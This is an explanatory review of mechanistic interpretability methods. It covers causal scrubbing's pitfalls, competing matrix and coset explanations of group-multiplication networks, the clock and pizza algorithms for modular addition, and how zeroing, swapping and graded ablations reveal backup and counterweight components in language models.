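One response Méloux and colleagues discuss is to accept multiple explanations as long as they help people predict or control the network. Another is to prefer the simplest explanation, but in their experiments many circuits were about equally simple, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a different explanation. They see more promise in stricter criteria from causal abstraction, which would require an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and to justify leaving any component out. They also suggest combining several kinds of test.

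Finally, they acknowledge that a unique explanation may be unattainable. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but predict the same results in every experiment. This comparison fits explanations that remain equivalent under every possible intervention, but not the OR and NAND readings above, which a single swap could tell apart.

A researcher may not need a unique explanation if all the remaining explanations make the same predictions for the interventions that matter. Khanzadeh and colleagues turn this idea into a procedure that repeatedly picks an intervention on which the remaining explanations disagree, runs it on the real system, and discards the explanations whose predictions were wrong. The procedure stops when no intervention within the budget would separate the explanations that are left. On the coloured digits, it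 took an average of 13.6 interventions per image.

The guarantee holds only if the initial candidates include the right explanation. When a network bypassed a unit that every candidate relied on, the procedure could finish normally and still give a false guarantee about interventions on that unit. Twenty more randomly chosen interventions exposed 69% of these false guarantees.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two networks share an algorithm without identifying the algorithm. They make variants of each network by altering components that seem irrelevant to the task, then check whether the internal activations of one network's variants are as similar to the other network's activations as to those of the original. On the task with Mary and John, average similarity scores were 0.73 within the GPT-2 family of language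 models, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two families. This agrees with earlier circuit studies of the same models. But researchers must first decide which components are irrelevant, so any mistakes in finding the circuit carry over into the comparison.

### Causal scrubbing

In causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research published in 2022, the researcher writes the explanation as a graph of steps and matches each step to part of the network. Working back from the output, the researcher replaces the input to each part with another input that should give the same value at that step if the explanation is correct. Parts that supposedly don't matter receive a random input. The researcher then compares the network's average performance before and after these replacements.

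*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* tested the method on small artificial programs whose workings were known. One program added four digits in a fixed order, and the researchers tried hypotheses with all 24 possible orders. Reversing the two digits in the first addition made no difference, because the partial sums stay the same. Other changes increased the error, which grew with the number of partial sums the hypothesis got wrong. Scrubbing can therefore distinguish algorithms that give identical answers, provided the hypothesis specifies the intermediate steps.

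If two methods give the same output for a single step of a hypothesis, causal scrubbing can't tell them apart. For example, if the hypothesis is only that one part of the network sorts a list, scrubbing tests whether that part returns a sorted list. Quicksort and mergesort, two standard sorting methods, would both pass. An experiment on a program that answered a yes-or-no question about two digits confirmed the problem. A hypothesis that described a different calculation with the same answers had zero error, as did the correct hypothesis. A commenter on the article pointed out that a hypothesis that divides quicksort into several steps would fail on a network that runs mergesort.

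A hypothesis also can't fail if it allows no replacements. For example, if every component is assumed to carry all the information in the input, nothing can be replaced, so the network's performance can't change.

More seriously, scrubbing can accept a hypothesis that predicts different outputs from the network's. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* describes a program that is supposed to compute the XOR of two bits but always returns the first bit, so it is right half the time. A false hypothesis says that it returns the second bit. To test this, the researcher keeps the second bit fixed and randomises the first. The program gets worse on some inputs and better on others, so its average error remains 0.5 and scrubbing accepts the hypothesis.

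The same cancellation can affect a program that does better than chance. Another example is a program that adds up a list of numbers, the last of which is either +1 or −1, and mistakenly adds 2 to the total. Its average error is 2. The false hypothesis is that the program ignores the last number. Randomising that number leaves the error at 2 in half of the cases, reduces it to 0 in a quarter and raises it to 4 in a quarter, so the average is still 2.

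Checking the error on each input separately would expose both mistakes. A commenter proposed another remedy, which is to compare the altered network's outputs with the original network's instead of comparing two average errors. Neither remedy would help with the sorting example, where the outputs themselves are the same. Another reply to the article makes the general point that "false hypotheses can make true predictions".

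### Subcircuits 34 and 44

A 2026 series of articles, "Which Circuit is it?", put two candidate explanations of one small network through increasingly demanding tests. The network computes XOR with two hidden layers of two neurons each. *How Far Can Observation Take Us?* reports that several of the network's subcircuits gave the right answer on all four inputs. The two best candidates were subcircuits 34 and 44, where the number indicates which neurons are kept.

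The researchers compared the subcircuits with two input-output tests. They added noise to the inputs, then tried inputs far outside the training range, such as 0 and 10 instead of 0 and 1. No subcircuit did clearly better on either test. In a second network, trained without noise, one subcircuit did better on noisy inputs and another did better on unfamiliar ones.

The researchers next overwrote activations of individual neurons. When they used values from the neurons' normal range, subcircuit 34 matched the full network slightly better than subcircuit 44. Extreme values did not help to choose between the two. Most candidates passed when the researchers inserted these values inside the subcircuits, probably because the neurons' outputs level off at high values, and every candidate failed when they inserted them outside.

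*Comparing Across Possible Worlds* then treated each subcircuit as a single component and swapped activations between runs on different inputs. The four scores below differ in which part of the network the researchers replaced and in the direction of the swap.

| Score | Activations pasted in | A good subcircuit should | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The subcircuit's, from the original run into another run | bring back the original output | Several perfect scores |
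| Necessity | The subcircuit's, from another run into the original run | remove the original output | Several perfect scores |
| Completeness | Everything else's, from the original run into another run | not bring back the original output | 34 scores highest |
| Independence | Everything else's, from another run into the original run | leave the original output in place | 34 scores highest |

Replacing the rest of the network separated the leading candidates because it could show whether something outside the subcircuit also contributed to the answer. Replacing the subcircuit itself did not separate them. These results come from a single tiny network, so the ranking of the four scores may not carry over to others.

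Even then, the researchers had settled only which neurons belong to the explanation. Subcircuit 34 has several versions with the same neurons but different connections between them. Some of these versions do not contain one another, so they describe different routes through the network, yet all of them received the same four scores.

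## How did two teams find different algorithms in the same network?

In 2023 and 2024, two teams trained networks of the same design on the same task but described different algorithms. The task is to combine two permutations, which are ways of rearranging a row of objects. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network multiplies matrices. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the set-up and concluded that the network sorts permutations into sets called cosets and finds the answer by elimination. Both teams supported their explanations with ablations.

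The networks are small enough to run on every possible input, and mathematicians understand the task completely. Even so, Stander and colleagues found it very hard to be confident in any conclusion.

### Permutations, matrices and cosets

Let b be the permutation that swaps the letters in first and third place, and a the one that swaps the letters in first and second. Doing b and then a turns ABC into CBA and then into BCA. Mathematicians write this combination as ab, reading from right to left. The order matters, because doing a and then b gives CAB.

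The 120 permutations of five letters form a group called S5, where combining two permutations means applying one after the other. The network receives an ordered pair of permutations (a, b) and has to pick their combination, ab, from the 120 candidates.

A representation assigns a matrix to each permutation so that multiplying matrices matches combining permutations. The simplest one puts a 1 in row i and column j if the letter that started in place j ends in place i, and a 0 everywhere else:

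```
a:  0 1 0      b:  0 0 1      ab:  0 1 0
    1 0 0          0 1 0           0 0 1
    0 0 1          1 0 0           1 0 0
```

Mathematicians can split such matrices into smaller building blocks called irreducible representations, or irreps. S5 has seven, and two matter most here. The sign irrep assigns +1 to an even permutation (one that takes an even number of swaps) and −1 to an odd one. The standard irrep uses 4 × 4 matrices. It is what remains of the 5 × 5 version of the matrices above after removing a part that is the same for every permutation.

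A coset is a set of permutations. For the letters A, B and C, the two permutations that leave C last (ABC and BAC) form a subgroup, because applying one after another always gives one of the two. The cosets of this subgroup divide all six permutations into three pairs, grouped either by where C ends up (last, middle or first) or by which letter ends up last (C, B or A).

### The matrix explanation

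The network has a separate embedding, or lookup table, for each of its two inputs, then a hidden layer of 128 neurons, and finally an output layer that gives each of the 120 candidates a logit. Each neuron adds a number that depends on a to a number that depends on b. It then applies the ReLU function, which keeps a positive sum and turns a negative one into 0:

neuron = ReLU(L(a) + R(b))

According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network works in three steps:

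1. The embeddings turn a and b into their matrices, ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. The hidden layer multiplies the matrices, which gives ρ(ab).
3. For each candidate c, the output layer multiplies ρ(ab) by the matrix of the permutation that undoes c, and adds up the diagonal of the result. This sum is the trace.

If c is the right answer, undoing it puts every letter back where it started, and the trace is at its maximum. With the 3 × 3 matrices above, the trace is the number of letters in their original places. The right answer BCA scores 3, the three candidates one swap away from it score 1, and the other two score 0.

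Chughtai and colleagues gave four kinds of evidence for this, mostly from one network trained on S5. First, the logits matched the predicted traces. Their correlation was 0.77 with the traces of the standard irrep, 0.51 with those of the sign irrep, and zero with those of all other irreps. Together the two irreps accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the logits.

Second, the entries of the same two irreps accounted for almost all the variation in the embeddings. The embeddings used only 17 of a possible 120 dimensions, 16 for the entries of a 4 × 4 matrix and 1 for the sign.

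Third, each neuron that fired belonged to just one irrep, 119 to the standard irrep and 7 to the sign irrep. The other 2 never fired. Chughtai and colleagues could recover the entries of ρ(ab) from the hidden layer almost exactly. However, ρ(ab) accounted for only 11.3% of the variation in the standard irrep's neurons, while ρ(a) and ρ(b) separately accounted for 76.7%.

The fourth kind of evidence was ablation. The researchers measured the network's loss, which is near 0 when the network gives the right answer almost all the probability and about 4.8 when it spreads the probability evenly over 120 candidates. Removing the directions that held the standard irrep's ρ(ab) raised the loss from 0.0000024 to 7.55. Removing the directions for ρ(a) and ρ(b) made no difference. This is expected under the proposed algorithm, because its last step uses only their product, ρ(ab).

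### The coset explanation

Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S5 and 100 on S6, the permutations of six objects. When they plotted L(a) and R(b) for single neurons, they found only a few distinct values, each corresponding to a coset.

The simplest example is a neuron that helps to work out whether ab is even or odd. L(a) is +1 if a is even and −1 if a is odd, and R(b) is the other way round:

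| a | b | L(a) + R(b) | After ReLU | ab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| even | even | 0 | 0 | even |
| odd | odd | 0 | 0 | even |
| even | odd | 2 | 2 | odd |
| odd | even | −2 | 0 | odd |

If this neuron fires, ab must be odd. If it doesn't fire, ab could be odd or even, because ReLU has turned the −2 in the last row into a 0. A second neuron with all the signs reversed fires for the last row and no other, so ab is odd if either neuron fires and even if neither does. Every network that Stander and colleagues trained had at least two sign neurons.

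The two teams agree about these neurons because multiplying signs is the same as multiplying 1 × 1 matrices, but they disagree about all the others.

Suppose the network has to work out whether ab puts the letter A in fifth place. First b moves A to some place, k. Then a fills the fifth place with whatever is in some place, m. A ends up fifth only if k and m are the same. One neuron can check this by addition:

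| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L(a), if a fills fifth place from here | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| R(b), if b moves A here | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The sum is 0 exactly when the places match. Of the 25 combinations, 10 give a positive sum, so the neuron fires and rules out A in fifth place. Another 10 give a negative sum, and a partner neuron with reversed signs can fire for those. The same test can be applied to each of the five letters in each of the five places. The 25 answers together leave only one permutation, so the network never has to multiply two matrices larger than 1 × 1.

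### Why the ablations fit both explanations

The entry in row 5, column 1 of a permutation's 5 × 5 matrix is 1 if the letter A ends up in fifth place and 0 if it doesn't, so it records whether the permutation belongs to a particular coset. Removing the directions that hold the matrix entries therefore also removes the information about cosets. Both explanations predict that the loss will then rise sharply, so the ablation was a weak test between them.

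The match between logits and traces is also consistent with both algorithms. The trace in step 3 is the number of letters that ab and c put in the same place, which equals the number of these cosets that ab and c share. A network that counted shared cosets would therefore give every candidate the same score as the 5 × 5 matrices do. The trace of the standard irrep is always one lower, which doesn't affect the ranking. Stander and colleagues prove a more general version of this relationship between traces and cosets.

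They also report finding no evidence of a lookup table of matrices, or of matrix multiplication, except for the sign irrep. Chughtai and colleagues did recover the entries of ρ(ab) from the hidden layer, but this would be possible with either algorithm, because a network that had located every letter by elimination would also contain those entries.

In their own ablations, Stander and colleagues removed every neuron that didn't respond to cosets, and accuracy stayed the same in 126 of the 128 networks. This supports the idea that the networks compute their answers with the coset neurons. But over 99% of the neurons responded to cosets, so the test removed very few, and the matrix explanation relies on the same neurons.

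### Edits to 128 networks

Stander and colleagues thought observation alone was inconclusive, so they also edited the networks in ways meant to break a coset circuit. The table gives averages over the 128 networks trained on S5 and adds what the matrix explanation would predict.

| Edit | Accuracy | Loss | Does the matrix explanation predict otherwise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ | |
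| Exchange the left and right embeddings | 1% | 4.76 | No, because the order of a and b matters |
| Reverse the sign of the left input | 0% | 22.39 | No, because ρ(ab) becomes −ρ(ab) and the ranking turns upside down |
| Reverse the sign of the right input | 0% | 22.36 | No, for the same reason |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ | No, because the two minus signs cancel |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 3.69 × 10⁻¹³ | It makes no prediction |

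The first four edits were also weak tests, but the last looks more promising. If coset neurons come in pairs because ReLU discards negative sums, then replacing ReLU with a function that keeps them should lower the loss, and it did, by a factor of about five million. Stander and colleagues call this a very strange property that the matrix explanation does not predict. But the result is also consistent with that explanation, which doesn't specify how the neurons carry out the multiplication.

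Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, then made the same edits to networks for which the coset explanation had to be false. These networks added numbers modulo 53, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 53. Because 53 is prime, this group has only trivial subgroups and therefore no useful cosets. Every edit still had an effect in the same direction as before. Accuracy was 4% after exchanging the embeddings, 0% after reversing one sign and 99.7% after reversing both. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value cut the loss from 0.0711 to 0.0045.

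Wu and colleagues explain the absolute-value result by noting that ReLU(x) equals half of x plus half of |x|. In their analysis, the x terms cancel when the output layer adds up the neurons, so only the |x| terms matter. Replacing ReLU(x) with |x| therefore roughly doubles the logits, which makes a network that is already right more confident. If every input had the average loss, doubling the logits would reduce that loss to between about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ and 4 × 10⁻¹², depending on how the network spreads its remaining probability over the wrong answers. The measured loss is within that range.

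Each of these edits changes the whole network in the same way for every input and uses no donor, so none of them is a swap.

The better evidence for cosets is observational. The matrix explanation does not explain why a neuron would have only a few distinct values that line up with cosets. Stander and colleagues also compared which logits each neuron raises and lowers. The average correlation was 81.4% for neurons associated with the same coset. It was −0.2% for neurons whose subgroups were only of the same type (for example, one that keeps the first letter in place and one that keeps the second), even though these neurons often belong to the same irrep. So neurons that share a coset have similar effects on the logits, and sharing an irrep is not enough to produce that similarity.

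### What both explanations left out

Wu and colleagues concluded that both teams were right about single neurons, but that neither had explained precisely how the neurons combine to give the answer. Chughtai and colleagues didn't explain how neurons that only add and apply ReLU could multiply matrices. Stander and colleagues didn't say which of the many possible values for L and R the network uses, or exactly how the output layer weights the results.

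The missing piece was a set of vectors. In S5, imagine five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions, much like the four corners of a tetrahedron in three. Every matrix of the standard irrep moves these points onto one another. Wu and colleagues found that each neuron corresponds to a pair of the five vectors, v and w, and that all 25 pairs share one further vector, u. Up to scaling, the neuron has

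L(a) = v · ρ(a)u and R(b) = −u · ρ(b)w

and it adds −v · ρ(c)w times its activation to the logit of candidate c. After some rearranging, the sum over all the pairs is

logit of c = −Σ (v · ρ(a⁻¹cb⁻¹)w) × ReLU(u · v − u · w)

where a⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes a. If c = ab, then a⁻¹cb⁻¹ changes nothing, and the first factor is just v · w. For vectors of length 1, that is 1 if v and w are the same and −¼ if they are different. But if they are the same, the ReLU factor is 0, so only the pairs with −¼ count, and the minus sign in front turns them into positive contributions. For a wrong candidate, the matrix moves some w onto a different v. The first factor is then 1 for that pair, and some of these pairs lower the logit. The right answer therefore gets the highest score.

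This form explains both teams' observations. L(a) is a combination of the entries of ρ(a), as Chughtai and colleagues found. It also depends only on which of the five vectors the inverse of a sends v to, so it has at most five values, one for each coset, as Stander and colleagues found. Wu and colleagues also proved the converse, that any function with both properties must have this form.

Their explanation also solved a puzzle from the first paper, where the networks learned one of S5's two irreps with 4 × 4 matrices much more often than the other. The irrep they learned more often needs a set of 5 vectors, and so at least 25 neurons, while the other needs 10 vectors and at least 100 neurons.

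### Proving that a network is accurate

Wu and colleagues tested the explanations without interventions. They used each one to prove that a network gets at least a certain share of inputs right, on the principle that someone who understands a network should be able to guarantee its accuracy without trying every input. The proof has four steps:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
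2. Work out the idealised network's margin, which is how far the right answer's logit is above the best wrong one.
3. Calculate a limit on how far the real network's logits can be from the idealised ones, in a way that could hurt the right answer.
4. Count the inputs for which the margin is larger than this limit. The real network must be right on all of them.

For example, if the right answer leads by 10 in the idealised network and the real network can reduce that lead by at most 6, the real network is right. If it could reduce the lead by 12, the proof can't guarantee the answer for that input. A false explanation leads to an idealised network that is far from the real one, which lowers the guaranteed accuracy towards 0% but can't make the guarantee wrong.

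The test also measures speed, because running all 14,400 pairs gives the exact accuracy without any understanding of the network. In the vector explanation, the margin is the same for every pair, so a single run of the idealised network is enough. The whole proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every pair.

Across 100 networks trained on S5, the vector explanation guaranteed an average accuracy of 50.4%. The guaranteed accuracy was close to 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for most of the others. Wu and colleagues examined the failures and found that many of the networks did not fit the explanation. In some, u differed between neurons, and in others, some pairs of vectors were missing. In the 55% of networks with neither fault, the average guaranteed accuracy was 91.7%.

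All the networks that Wu and colleagues examined had the properties the two earlier teams reported. A researcher who checked only for those properties would have thought the same explanation fitted every network.

The coset explanation guaranteed 0% for every network. This is only limited evidence against it, because Wu and colleagues had to fill its gaps with pessimistic assumptions, and they warn that some may have been more pessimistic than necessary. Although a high guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, a low one may only mean that the proof was loose.

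*Sequential Group Composition* (2026) credits Wu and colleagues with unifying the two explanations. Wu and colleagues call their work a step towards unifying them, and say they understand only about half of the networks they examined. Theorists have continued to study the irreps, and both *Sequential Group Composition* and *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) analyse how networks learn them during training.

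### The clock and the pizza

Researchers have had a similar disagreement about modular addition, in which 10 o'clock plus 3 hours makes 1 o'clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two small transformers to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention, which gives all positions equal weight. Both learned to place the numbers around circles, but Zhong and colleagues concluded that the transformers used the circles differently.

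The clock algorithm adds the angles of the two numbers and reads the answer off the circle. To add angles, the network has to multiply coordinates, because cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. The pizza algorithm instead takes the midpoint between the two numbers and checks which slice of the disc it falls in. For one circle, with w as the angle between neighbouring numbers in the simplest case, the logits for candidate c are

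clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the pizza formula is close to 0 when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, the centre of the disc, although their sums are 8 and 10. A network can get around this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders.

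Zhong and colleagues used this weakness to tell the algorithms apart. They ablated everything in the embeddings except one circle. In the network with constant attention, accuracy dropped to zero for certain differences between a and b, as expected for the pizza algorithm. In the network with ordinary attention, accuracy didn't depend on the difference. The first network's overall accuracy, 32.8%, is much less informative than this pattern of errors.

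Two later papers argue that the algorithms are not really different. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, compare both algorithms to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. Each remainder picks out a coset, which is the set of numbers that leave that remainder, and the answer is the number in both cosets.

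A prime such as 59 has no useful cosets. McCracken and colleagues propose that the networks use approximate cosets, sets of numbers that lie close together on one of the circles. Each neuron fires for one such set, and combining several circles narrows the answer to a single number. They found this pattern in transformers and simpler networks with one to four layers. They suggest that it extends to permutations, where Stander and colleagues found exact cosets, but they have not tested the groups in between.

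If they are right, the networks that Wu and colleagues used as a control have more in common with coset networks than the absence of subgroups suggests. That might partly explain why both kinds of network responded to the edits in the same way. The control would still show that the edits can't establish exact cosets.

McCracken and colleagues allow that clock and pizza circuits may differ in detail, just as two programs can run the same search with different data structures. This fits Zhong and colleagues' findings, since explanations at different levels of detail can both be right. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further, arguing that the clock circuit does not occur naturally in practice. They downloaded one trained network of each type from Zhong and colleagues and examined groups of neurons that use the same circle.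 In both networks, the inputs to these neurons formed the flat disc that the pizza algorithm produces, with more than 99% of the variation in two dimensions.

That is strong evidence against the original description of the clock network, at least for this stage of the computation. But Zhong and colleagues also measured how much the correct answer's logit depends on the difference between a and b, on a scale from 0 (entirely) to 1 (not at all). The network with constant attention scored 0.17 and the one with ordinary attention scored 0.85. So even if both networks start from the same disc, they must differ elsewhere in the computation.

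## What changes when ablations and swaps are run on the same language model?

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, ran ablations and swaps on the same 12 neurons of Qwen3-0.6B, a pretrained language model with 0.6 billion parameters. Only zero ablation had a noticeable effect. The model answered ten questions about capital cities, each with two options labelled A and B. Yavuz picked neurons that had the largest effect when set to zero, then measured the margin, which is the logit of the correct letter minus the logit of the wrong one.

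| Replacement for the neurons' activations | Median fall in the margin |
|---|---|
| Zeros | 27% |
| Average over other capital questions | 0% |
| Activations from a question with the same correct letter | 0% |
| Activations from a question with the other correct letter | −1% |
| Zeros, but in 12 random neurons | 0% |

If the neurons carried the correct letter, swapping in activations from a question whose correct answer was the other letter should have pushed the model towards the wrong answer. Instead, the margin rose very slightly.

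The zeroing results alone would have looked like good evidence that the neurons help compute the answer. Zeroing random neurons had no effect. Zeroing several of the chosen neurons together lowered the margin by almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. Zeroing the same 12 neurons on ten new questions lowered the margin by 24%.

The neurons' activations hardly changed from question to question. Their typical size was 2.53, but they typically differed from their average by only 0.12. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* proves why this matters in a network whose components simply add their contributions to the output:

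change from zeroing = −weight × activation on the base input

change from a swap = weight × (activation on the donor − activation on the base)

Here the weight is how strongly the output depends on the component. With Yavuz's figures, a swap should have roughly a twentieth of the effect of zeroing, or about 1% of the margin. The additive formula is a reasonable guide in this case because the measured effects were also additive.

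The neurons therefore behave much like the constant component in the four-phrase network. A signal that is the same for every question will also transfer to new questions, even though researchers usually count such transfer as evidence for an explanation.

All the donor prompts were capital questions in the same format. The neurons might still carry something these prompts share, such as the fact that the answer should be a letter. Using one in a different format could test this.

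### When the wrong content does more harm than none

The formulas also allow the opposite result, for example when a component's activation has opposite signs on the two prompts. *Beyond Importance* (Guo, Du and Chen, 2026) reports a case like this in GPT-2 small, using factual prompts such as "Yahoo! Tech is owned by".

They zeroed or swapped the output of each attention and MLP layer at the last position of the prompt. In the first MLP layer, swapping had 2.31 times the effect of zeroing, measured by the average squared change in the margin. For example, inserting that layer's output from the prompt "Cologne Carnival can be found in" moved the correct answer, "Yahoo", from first place in the model's ranking to 95th. Zero ablation ranked this layer only ninth of 24 in importance.

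To find out what the layer carries, Guo and colleagues varied what the donor had in common with the base prompt. They scaled the squared change in the margin by how much the margin normally varies between prompts:

| Donor prompt | First MLP layer | A late attention layer |
|---|---|---|
| Different subject and different relation | 0.214 | 0.067 |
| Same subject | 0.172 | 0.014 |
| Same relation | 0.081 | little change from 0.067 |

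The relation is the kind of fact, such as who owns something. The first MLP layer appears to carry mostly the relation, because swapping in activations from a donor with the same relation does much less harm. The attention layer appears to carry mostly the subject. Zeroing the layers could not have revealed this difference.

On the task with Mary and John, zeroing the first MLP layer hurt performance more than swapping it. A component's useful output can therefore vary between prompts in one task and stay steady in another, so a comparison of zeroing with swapping on one task may not hold for another.

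### From Scar to Simba

Yavuz's second study followed up a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire. Qwen3-32B answered "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*, but answered "Simba" after researchers removed 18 neurons. Removing 18 random neurons left the probability of "Scar" at 0.91. The demonstration showed that the group mattered, but not whether the model needed all 18 neurons or whether removing a different group would have had the same effect.

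Yavuz used smaller models and two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model has to identify Simba first and then Scar. The donor was the question for the first step alone, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", whose answer is "Simba".

For each two-step question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons whose donor activations had large estimated or measured effects. With 12 neurons, Yavuz could test all 4,096 subsets. An answer counts as flipped if the model comes to prefer the intermediate name over the final one.

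| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Flips after swapping the 12 selected neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Flips after swapping 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fewest neurons needed for the *Lion King* question | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Questions where two subsets with no neuron in common each cause a flip | 3 | 7 | 7 |

The swaps raised the logit of the intermediate name ("Simba") by a median of 4.1 and lowered that of the final answer ("Scar") by 3.7. Yavuz also zeroed groups of neurons selected for their effect when zeroed, which raised the intermediate name's logit by only 2.7 but lowered the final answer's by 5.4.

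Some of the swap's effect was general damage. Swapping in activations from an unrelated two-step question cut the margin by 85% to 92%, depending on the model, whereas the matching donor cut it by 152% to 189%, and a cut of more than 100% flips the answer. Yavuz therefore does not claim that the neurons encode only the intermediate name.

The neurons may carry whatever answer the model is about to give, since "Simba" is the answer to the donor question. A donor such as "Who is the mother of the main character of The Lion King?" could test this. If the neurons carry the upcoming answer, the model should switch to "Sarabi". If they carry the character the model identifies in the first step, the answer should stay "Scar", because that character is Simba in both questions.

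In the cases in the last row of the table, two researchers with rival explanations could name entirely different neurons, and each could show that swapping them flips the answer. Such cases were more common when the model was less confident in its original answer. Among the questions that flipped, 13 of the 15 with a margin below 4 had non-overlapping subsets, compared with 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, so this pattern needs confirming on new data.

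Yavuz identified the non-overlapping subsets from the margin, without checking what the model would then write. In Qwen3-1.7B, the four small subsets that made the model write "Simba" all shared the same two neurons.

The study is also limited by its small models, none of which was tested on more than 11 questions. The selection method favored neurons that have a strong effect individually, so it may have missed ones that matter only in combination. Yavuz intervened only at the last position in the prompt and used one random control group per question. Yavuz also did not test Goodfire's 18 neurons, so we can't draw conclusions about them from these results.

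### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Ablating a component can also change what other components do. Wang and colleagues removed the heads in GPT-2 small that copy the correct name to the output, and found that other heads copied it instead. They called these other heads Backup Name Mover Heads.

*The Hydra Effect* described a similar effect in Chinchilla 7B, a DeepMind language model. When the researchers ablated one attention layer, later layers compensated for part of the loss. The paper also found that late MLP layers normally suppress the model's top candidate for the next word.

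In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) resample-ablated an attention head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M and, for each word, found the neuron that compensated most. That neuron typically pushed against the correct output before the ablation and pushed less hard afterwards. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

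### Two accounts of self-repair

A component that seems to repair the damage from an ablation might be a backup that stays inactive until the main component fails, or a counterweight that always subtracts an amount proportional to the main component's signal. When a researcher removes that signal, the counterweight subtracts less, so the output falls by less than the full amount. Similarly, when someone's income falls, they owe less under the same tax rules, so their take-home pay falls by less than their income.

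Suppose that removing an early component's signal raises a later component's contribution by 1. Both accounts can explain this, but they may differ when the researcher removes only half of the signal:

| Strength of the early signal | Change if the later component is a backup | Change if it is a counterweight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (normal) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| 0 (removed) | +1 | +1 |

In this example, the backup switches on only when more than half of the signal is gone. A complete ablation tests just the last row, where the two accounts agree.

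Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, therefore changed the signal by degrees. Their prompts asked a model whether a statement was true or false, and each true statement had a false partner with nearly the same wording. They set the activation of an early neuron to

midpoint of the pair + λ × (base activation − partner activation) / 2

The dose, λ, is 1 in normal operation and −1 in a full swap. At 0, the activation is halfway between its values for the two statements, so it no longer indicates which statement the model was given.

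Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, so the midpoint is 3. Zeroing the neuron on the true statement is a dose of −3, well past a full swap. On the false statement, it is a dose of +3, which triples the signal instead of removing it. Zero ablation can therefore reverse the signal on one statement and strengthen it on the other. If the activation hardly differs between the statements, zeroing is an even more extreme dose.

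Mean ablation comes closer to removing the signal, though not for every prompt. Ahmad and colleagues calculated the doses for two name-copying heads in GPT-2 small and found that the typical dose was near 0 for both. But the dose fell outside the normal range of −1 to 1 for 8% of prompt pairs with one head and 40% with the other.

### Counterweights in five models

In each of four models, Ahmad and colleagues first found one or two neurons that accounted for just over half of the total effect on the true-or-false verdict. The models came from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families and had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

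They then measured how much later components contributed at each dose. To do this, they swapped the later component's activation for its value on the partner statement and recorded how far the verdict's margin fell. The results roughly followed a straight line:

contribution = baseline + γ × λ

A component with a negative γ is a counterweight, because it contributes more as the early signal weakens. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a positive γ a relay, since it passes the signal on. Of the 81 later components they tested, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. These proportions may be different elsewhere in the models, because the researchers chose components whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity.

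In Gemma, one neuron's contribution rose from −2.1 to +3.9 as the researchers weakened and then reversed the early signal. The neuron normally worked against the correct verdict, but supported it once the signal was reversed far enough.

Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines using doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested them at 0.5 and −0.5. The typical error was 9% of the component's range. This is evidence against a backup that stays inactive until some threshold, but it does not show that the response is linear. A gentle curve through the three original points predicted the new results better than the line did. Beyond a full swap, the responses levelled off.

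The researchers repeated the test in GPT-2 small, using the two name-copying heads as the early components. Of the ten later heads that this intervention could affect, seven were counterweights and two showed no reliable response. The remaining head had a curved response, apparently because it received much of the signal through another counterweight. When they also controlled that counterweight's activation, the curve became nearly straight.

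One of the seven counterweight heads had a slope of −0.89, while the next steepest slope was −0.13. Earlier research had identified the head with the steepest slope as one that suppresses the word the model is about to output.

### What freezing the backup heads shows

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe the same kind of heads as dormant backups. When they removed three name-copying heads from GPT-2 small, the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68, and the model's margin fell only from 2.57 to 2.29.

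Next, they removed the three heads while holding the backup heads at their normal outputs. The margin fell by a further 0.57, so the compensation does depend on a change in the backup heads. But the counterweight account predicts this too, because a counterweight held at its normal output can't subtract less, so freezing the backup heads does little to distinguish the two accounts.

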